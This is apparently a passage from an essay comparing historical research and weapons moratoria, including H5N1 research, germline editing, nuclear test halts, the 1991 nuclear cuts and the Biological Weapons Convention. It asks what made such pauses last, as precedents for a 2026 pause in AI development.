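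The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an assessment, but said the pause had brought the research more scrutiny. The researchers had both set the terms of the pause and decided when it had achieved its purpose. OpenAI is in the same position with its pause of September 2026.

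The American rules came on 21 February 2013, less than a month after the pause ended. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) explains that to get money from the US health department, researchers had to show, among other things, that the virus could arise in nature and that no safer method would answer the question. After accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped funding similar research on flu, SARS and MERS until it had a new policy, which took more than three years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension while officials replaced the latest policy. Epstein points out that none of these policies covers research the government doesn't pay for.

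### The edited twins

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child's descendants can inherit the change. For years NIH's advisory committee had said it would not "at present" consider proposals to do this in people. CRISPR, an editing method that appeared in 2012, made germline editing much easier.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, chaired the organising committee. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to create a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not restrict laboratory research. They also didn't say who would decide whether society agreed, or appoint anyone to receive warnings about a scientist who went ahead. In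 2017 a committee of the American academies made the message less clear by concluding that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none made the plans public. Chinese health regulations from 2003 already forbade what he did, but carried weak penalties. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

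Cook-Deegan had seen the danger in the Cline case two decades earlier, when he warned that "scientific priority and fame are powerfully seductive". Most scientists found the 2015 statement easy to obey because they had no wish to edit a baby. The statement only had to restrain the few who wanted to be first, and it gave them no reason to fear the consequences. Still, by early 2026 nobody else was known to have produced a gene-edited baby, so the norm had survived one breach. Some American start-ups have since said they want to develop embryo editing, and in 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

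### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first halt to nuclear testing began unevenly. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. It resumed testing in September because the United States and Britain had not joined. President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when the three countries were to begin treaty talks in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the halt anyway.

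In August 1959 the United States extended its testing halt only to the end of the year, while the Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. In December Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to test from January, though it would announce any decision to resume before testing. Starting in 1960, scientists at Los Alamos also ran about three dozen secret experiments that American officials didn't count as tests. Each involved a tiny nuclear reaction that released less energy than a pound of TNT.

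France had made no promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. This gave Moscow an argument for resuming tests, since France was a Western power, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union waited another year and a half. By the summer of 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, and Soviet weapons designers had new bombs to try. The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. In just over two months it set off more than 50 nuclear explosions, including the largest in history.

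American scientists could detect explosions in the air, but not the secret preparations for them. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but needed almost eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy decided never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year.

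A treaty might have saved the moratorium, but the negotiators couldn't agree on how often inspectors could visit suspicious sites. In 1963 the three governments avoided the problem by banning tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without on-site inspections, but they kept testing underground.

### Test halts since the 1990s

The second round of nuclear testing halts has lasted about ten times as long. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in October 1991. Congress imposed a nine-month halt on the United States a year later, and President Clinton extended it. Britain had to stop too because it tested in Nevada. France stopped in 1992, resumed for six tests in 1995 and 1996 despite worldwide protests, and then stopped for good. China stopped in July 1996. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998 and have kept their own halts since. North Korea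 never joined and tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

In 1996, governments agreed on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. But the organisation preparing for the treaty already runs more than 300 monitoring stations, and this network detected all six North Korean tests.

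The United States has given up fairly little by stopping nuclear tests. It had already carried out more than 1,000 and could check its weapons with computers and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. China had carried out only about 45, so the halt also preserved an American advantage.

The halts have come under more strain recently. On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that these would not involve nuclear explosions, but Vladimir Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a small secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the monitoring organisation said its stations had recorded nothing consistent with a test at that time, though its network could miss a small enough explosion.

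### Weapons cuts by announcement

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked for a Soviet response but didn't make the cuts conditional on one. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. There was no treaty, and neither side could inspect the other's warheads.

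Both sides had good reasons to want these weapons gone. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and neither side wanted thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered among new states. Germany had reunited, so American short-range missiles based there would have landed on German soil or on newly friendly countries.

The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons within a couple of years, much faster than negotiators had ever managed. But nobody outside Russia can say exactly how many warheads it destroyed, because outside estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 differ by thousands. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia did not carry out everything it announced, and Russia still has far more short-range weapons than the United States.

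### A treaty that one side betrayed

President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He limited American work on germs to defence and had the stocks destroyed over the next few years. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make biological weapons.

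The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with the Soviet Union as one of its sponsors. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no inspectorate. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

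Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it still has none. Inspections could have shown Soviet officials that Nixon had kept his word, though those officials might have continued their own weapons program anyway.

### Does a pause last when something replaces it?

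| Halt | Parties | Cost of stopping | Could others detect a breach? | Planned end | What replaced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 signers, then the whole field | Months of delay | Rarely, before publication | After an assessment of the hazards | Asilomar rules, then NIH guidelines | No known breach |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | 39 signers | A year's delay | Rarely, before publication | 60 days | US funding rules, a month late | Kept for a year |
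| Germline editing, 2015 | All scientists in the field | Low, except for anyone who wanted to be first | Rarely, before an announcement | When two conditions were met | Criminal law in China, after the breach | Broken by 2018 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three states | Rose as new designs waited | Yes in the air, not for small underground tests | One year, then extended | Nothing until 1963 | Ended by the Soviet Union after 34 months |
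| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Five states, later seven | Low for the United States | Yes, except for very small tests | Fixed terms at first, now none | A treaty not yet in force | No confirmed test by these states since 1998 |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Two states | Low | Only in part | None | Nothing | Thousands withdrawn, Russian compliance disputed |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The United States, then treaty members | Low for the United States | Hardly at all | None | A treaty without inspectors | Kept by the United States, broken by the Soviet Union |

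The recombinant DNA case is the best evidence that a pause lasts when rules or a treaty replace it. In the letter announcing their pause, Berg and his colleagues also asked for a conference and a committee to write rules. Fredrickson reported that the voluntary agreement then weakened before his guidelines were issued. He had an interest in showing that the guidelines were needed, but his account fits the collapse of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, which had no treaty to replace it.

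Two cases don't fit the pattern. Most of the weapons withdrawn under the promises of 1991 never came back, although nothing replaced those promises. The Soviet Union violated the binding treaty on biological weapons that had replaced Nixon's announcement. The nuclear test halts since the 1990s fit only partly, because they have continued even though the test ban treaty has not entered into force.

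Much of the difference comes from whether people still wanted to do what they had given up. American generals didn't miss germ weapons or nuclear artillery shells, so their promises needed little support. But gene splicing kept becoming more rewarding, and Soviet designers had new bombs to test in 1961. When people want to resume, a new rule helps only if someone can detect and punish breaches. NIH could cut off a scientist's grants, but no one had similar power over Biopreparat.

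Rules that replace a pause may also be a sign that the pause is working rather than the reason it works. People who still agree find it easier to write rules together, and they might have kept their promise for longer even without the rules.

Secrecy is also more useful in some fields than in others. Cline and He wanted credit for their work, so the world was likely to learn of it eventually. The Soviet Union only needed to have its germ weapons ready, which it could do without telling anyone. An AI company falls in between because it has to release a model to sell it but can use an unreleased one to speed up its own research.
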